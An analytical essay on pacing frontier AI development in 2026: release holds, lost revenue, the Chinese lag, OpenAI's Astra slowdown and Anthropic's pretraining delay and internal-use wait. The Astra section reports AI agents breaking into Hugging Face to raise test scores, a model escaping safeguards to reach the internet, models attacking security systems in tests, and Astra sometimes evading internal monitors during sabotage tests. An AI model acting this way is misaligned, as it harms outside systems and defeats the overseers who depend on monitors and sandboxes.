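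Suppose a developer's research runs 1.5 times as fast as before once it can use its newest model. The first developer finishes its model on 1 June, when its rival is two months of ordinary work behind. If the first model is on sale, the rival can use it, but as a customer it gets only half the benefit. Its research then runs at 1.25 times the ordinary speed until it finishes its own model. The table gives the research lead in months of work at the ordinary speed.

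| Rule in June and July | First developer's time alone on the market | Its research lead on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 7 weeks | 2.4 months |
| Release held until 1 August | None | 3.0 months |
| Release and use in research both held until 1 August | None | 2.0 months |

Under the second rule, the hold increases the first developer's internal lead, from 2.7 months to 4.0 if the newest model doubles the speed of research. The race still looks closer than it would have without the hold, because customers can choose between two equally good models on 1 August.

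The hold widens the research lead only if the rival would have gained something from the first model's release. If Anthropic's blocks on research use worked perfectly, the lead would be 3.0 months with or without a hold. The hold also wouldn't widen the lead over a rival that already had an equally good private model, because that rival wouldn't need the leader's. OpenAI may have been in that position in June, since one outside tester had apparently been using GPT-5.6 for months before its launch.

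This changes the incentives under simultaneous approval. A slow developer can still delay the leader's release by submitting late, but it goes without the leader's model while it stalls. The leader may also have finished a better model by the time officials approve the release.

The order against Fable 5 came a little closer to the third rule, because its ban on use by foreign nationals would have covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. AI Futures Notes suggests that the order may have delayed internal use, though not development. The effect was probably small. If 30 percent of a developer's researchers had to go back to an older model, research running at 1.5 times the ordinary speed would slow to about 1.35 times. Over the 18 days from 12 to 30 June, the developer would lose less than three days of ordinary work.

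The request to OpenAI was designed around a launch, so it limited which customers could use GPT-5.6 but left OpenAI's own researchers free to use it. If officials slowed development at all, they slowed it only slightly, and they did so through a rule about nationality, not this request.

### Does lost revenue slow the next model?

A release delay might still slow development by costing developers money. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, made this argument in June in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Ball wrote that developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Each week of delay therefore leaves less time to recover that cost.

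If the window lasts six months, the 13 days that OpenAI lost were about 7 percent of it. But a delay shortens the window only if the rival model that ends it is not delayed equally. Suppose a developer could release on 1 June and its rival will release a better model on 1 December. If officials delay only the first developer by two months, its window shrinks from six months to four. If they also delay the rival by two months, the window runs from 1 August to 1 February and is still six months long. Ball's argument is therefore much stronger against delays that fall on one company than against equal delays for all.

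Ball also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI almost everywhere in the world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve the hundred or so companies that the government approved. Restrictions could therefore slow development a great deal, because the same data centres train new models, but only if investors expect the restrictions to last. Venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the June restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

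Lost revenue could also make a company hurry. A developer that is still selling a successful model gains only the additional income when it launches a better one. If officials are holding its current model, the developer earns nothing from that model and so gains more by releasing the next one, provided that officials do not hold that one too.

There is little evidence for either effect. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, 56 days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, so losing 13 days of sales did not obviously leave it short of money for development. OpenAI did not obviously rush either, because it slowed some of its work on Astra in August. But a security incident and Astra's capabilities led to that slowdown, and OpenAI's original schedule is not public.

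Investors did not seem to mind when Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. Its current models stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so the delay cost it no immediate revenue. But the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, and one morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

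### How a delay compares with the Chinese lag

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected to the June restrictions because the president had declared a global AI race and promised to win it by favouring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", Sacks wrote. The restrictions could slow American developers without slowing their Chinese rivals.

Estimates vary widely on how far behind those rivals are. In June, Axios reported that two separate security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. In November, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter on that post thought the Chinese companies had begun to fall further behind because American developers had made distillation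 harder. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different abilities, since a model can match the leader at finding software flaws and trail it in other areas.

| Delay | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 13 days | 7% | 4% |
| Fable 5, 19 days | 10% | 5% |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, 6 weeks | 23% | 12% |

If China is 6 to 12 months behind, the June delays would have used up little of the lead even if they had stopped all development, which they didn't. Sacks's objection is stronger if China had already caught up on cybersecurity, because American companies could then have lost customers from the first day of the delays. But in that case the restrictions would also have done little for security, since attackers could have used a Chinese model instead.

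Delaying only the release of a model doesn't directly reduce America's technical lead, because American developers keep training. The delay might even protect the lead for a while, since Chinese developers can't distil an unreleased model. It is more likely to reduce American developers' sales. Use of open Chinese models had surged in the weeks before Axios published its report, but Axios linked the surge to customers trying to cut costs, so the surge isn't evidence that the restrictions drove customers away.

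Slowing development uses up the technical lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. Amodei opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

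### OpenAI slows its work on Astra

OpenAI restricted its own development in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had been trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

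OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for what it does) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but smaller training runs continued.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. According to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra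 model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that on 1 September the company concluded that Astra was at the Critical level but had safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. It had not announced a launch date, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that time was delay.

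Unlike a hold on release, these measures affected the company's own research, and their burden continued after the pause ended. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, including during training, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work needs. A model must also pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

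Astra seems better protected than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the better alignment, so the pause can't account for all of the improvement. But Astra was harder to monitor. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors, which the company's new controls partly depend on.

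The slowdown followed OpenAI's own test results and a real break-in. It worked like a fixed standard in that it did not depend on what competitors had ready, but OpenAI wrote the standard, judged whether it had met it and decided when to resume. OpenAI had further trouble in September, when it delayed training its most powerful models after one got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

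### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to guard the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and was not responding to any particular incident.

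Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to projects that include alignment. The move might matter more than the delay if they stay there.

In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Presumably its researchers can use the six weeks to find better training methods and improve models that are already pretrained, so the January run starts from a better position than the November one would have.

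Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can lose weeks in the race to launch its next model even if the whole field reaches dangerous AI only days later.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic had not published its original schedule.

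The second measure is a fixed waiting period for internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones.

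| Wait for each new model | AI matches the best human AI researchers (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland's figures in the second row are medians, with wide uncertainty, for waits of 60 to 90 days. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A developer that updates its model every few weeks might decide that few of the updates advance the frontier, which would shorten the delay.

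Each new model has to go through a wait, so the delays add up, but research continues with the previous model during each one. Suppose the previous model makes research run at 1.5 times the ordinary speed and the new one at twice that speed. In a 14-day wait, a developer using the previous model does work that would take 10.5 days with the new one, so each wait sets it back 3.5 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude remain once AI is improving itself. The total delay would then be 21 days, or 84 days if all research stopped during every wait. Häggström considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate.

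The wait could have a larger effect than these figures suggest if it changes who gets a model first. AI Futures Notes argues that once models can nearly automate AI research, companies should release them before using them for that research. A 14-day wait makes this possible, but a long government review could prevent it. If officials take 30 days to clear a model for release, its developer can use it for capability research for 16 days after the 14-day wait ends and before the public gets it.

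If Anthropic released a model on the day it finished training, rivals could use it for their research during the two-week wait while Anthropic could not. Anthropic would then have a reason to keep the model private until the wait ended, unless it could effectively block rivals from using the model for research. A law that applied the same wait to every developer's use of the model would remove that reason.

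### Did rivals slow down too?

In July Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer a general slowdown but each loses ground by slowing alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged this competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race. If so, a delay that rivals can see and believe might induce some of them to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

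OpenAI responded within hours of Amodei's announcement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. By early December, no rival had publicly matched Anthropic's six-week delay or its 14-day wait. OpenAI had held back some of its training in August and September, but for its own safety reasons.

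OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed common limits on pretraining. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. One measure would be perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The limit would be the same for everyone, so a developer could not cite competition with a rival as a reason to exceed it.

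In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on pre-training perplexity would help, though less than some alternatives. A developer could cheat, for instance by training a model never to use the letter Z. That model would be worse at predicting ordinary text and so might stay within the limit, but it could still be extremely capable.
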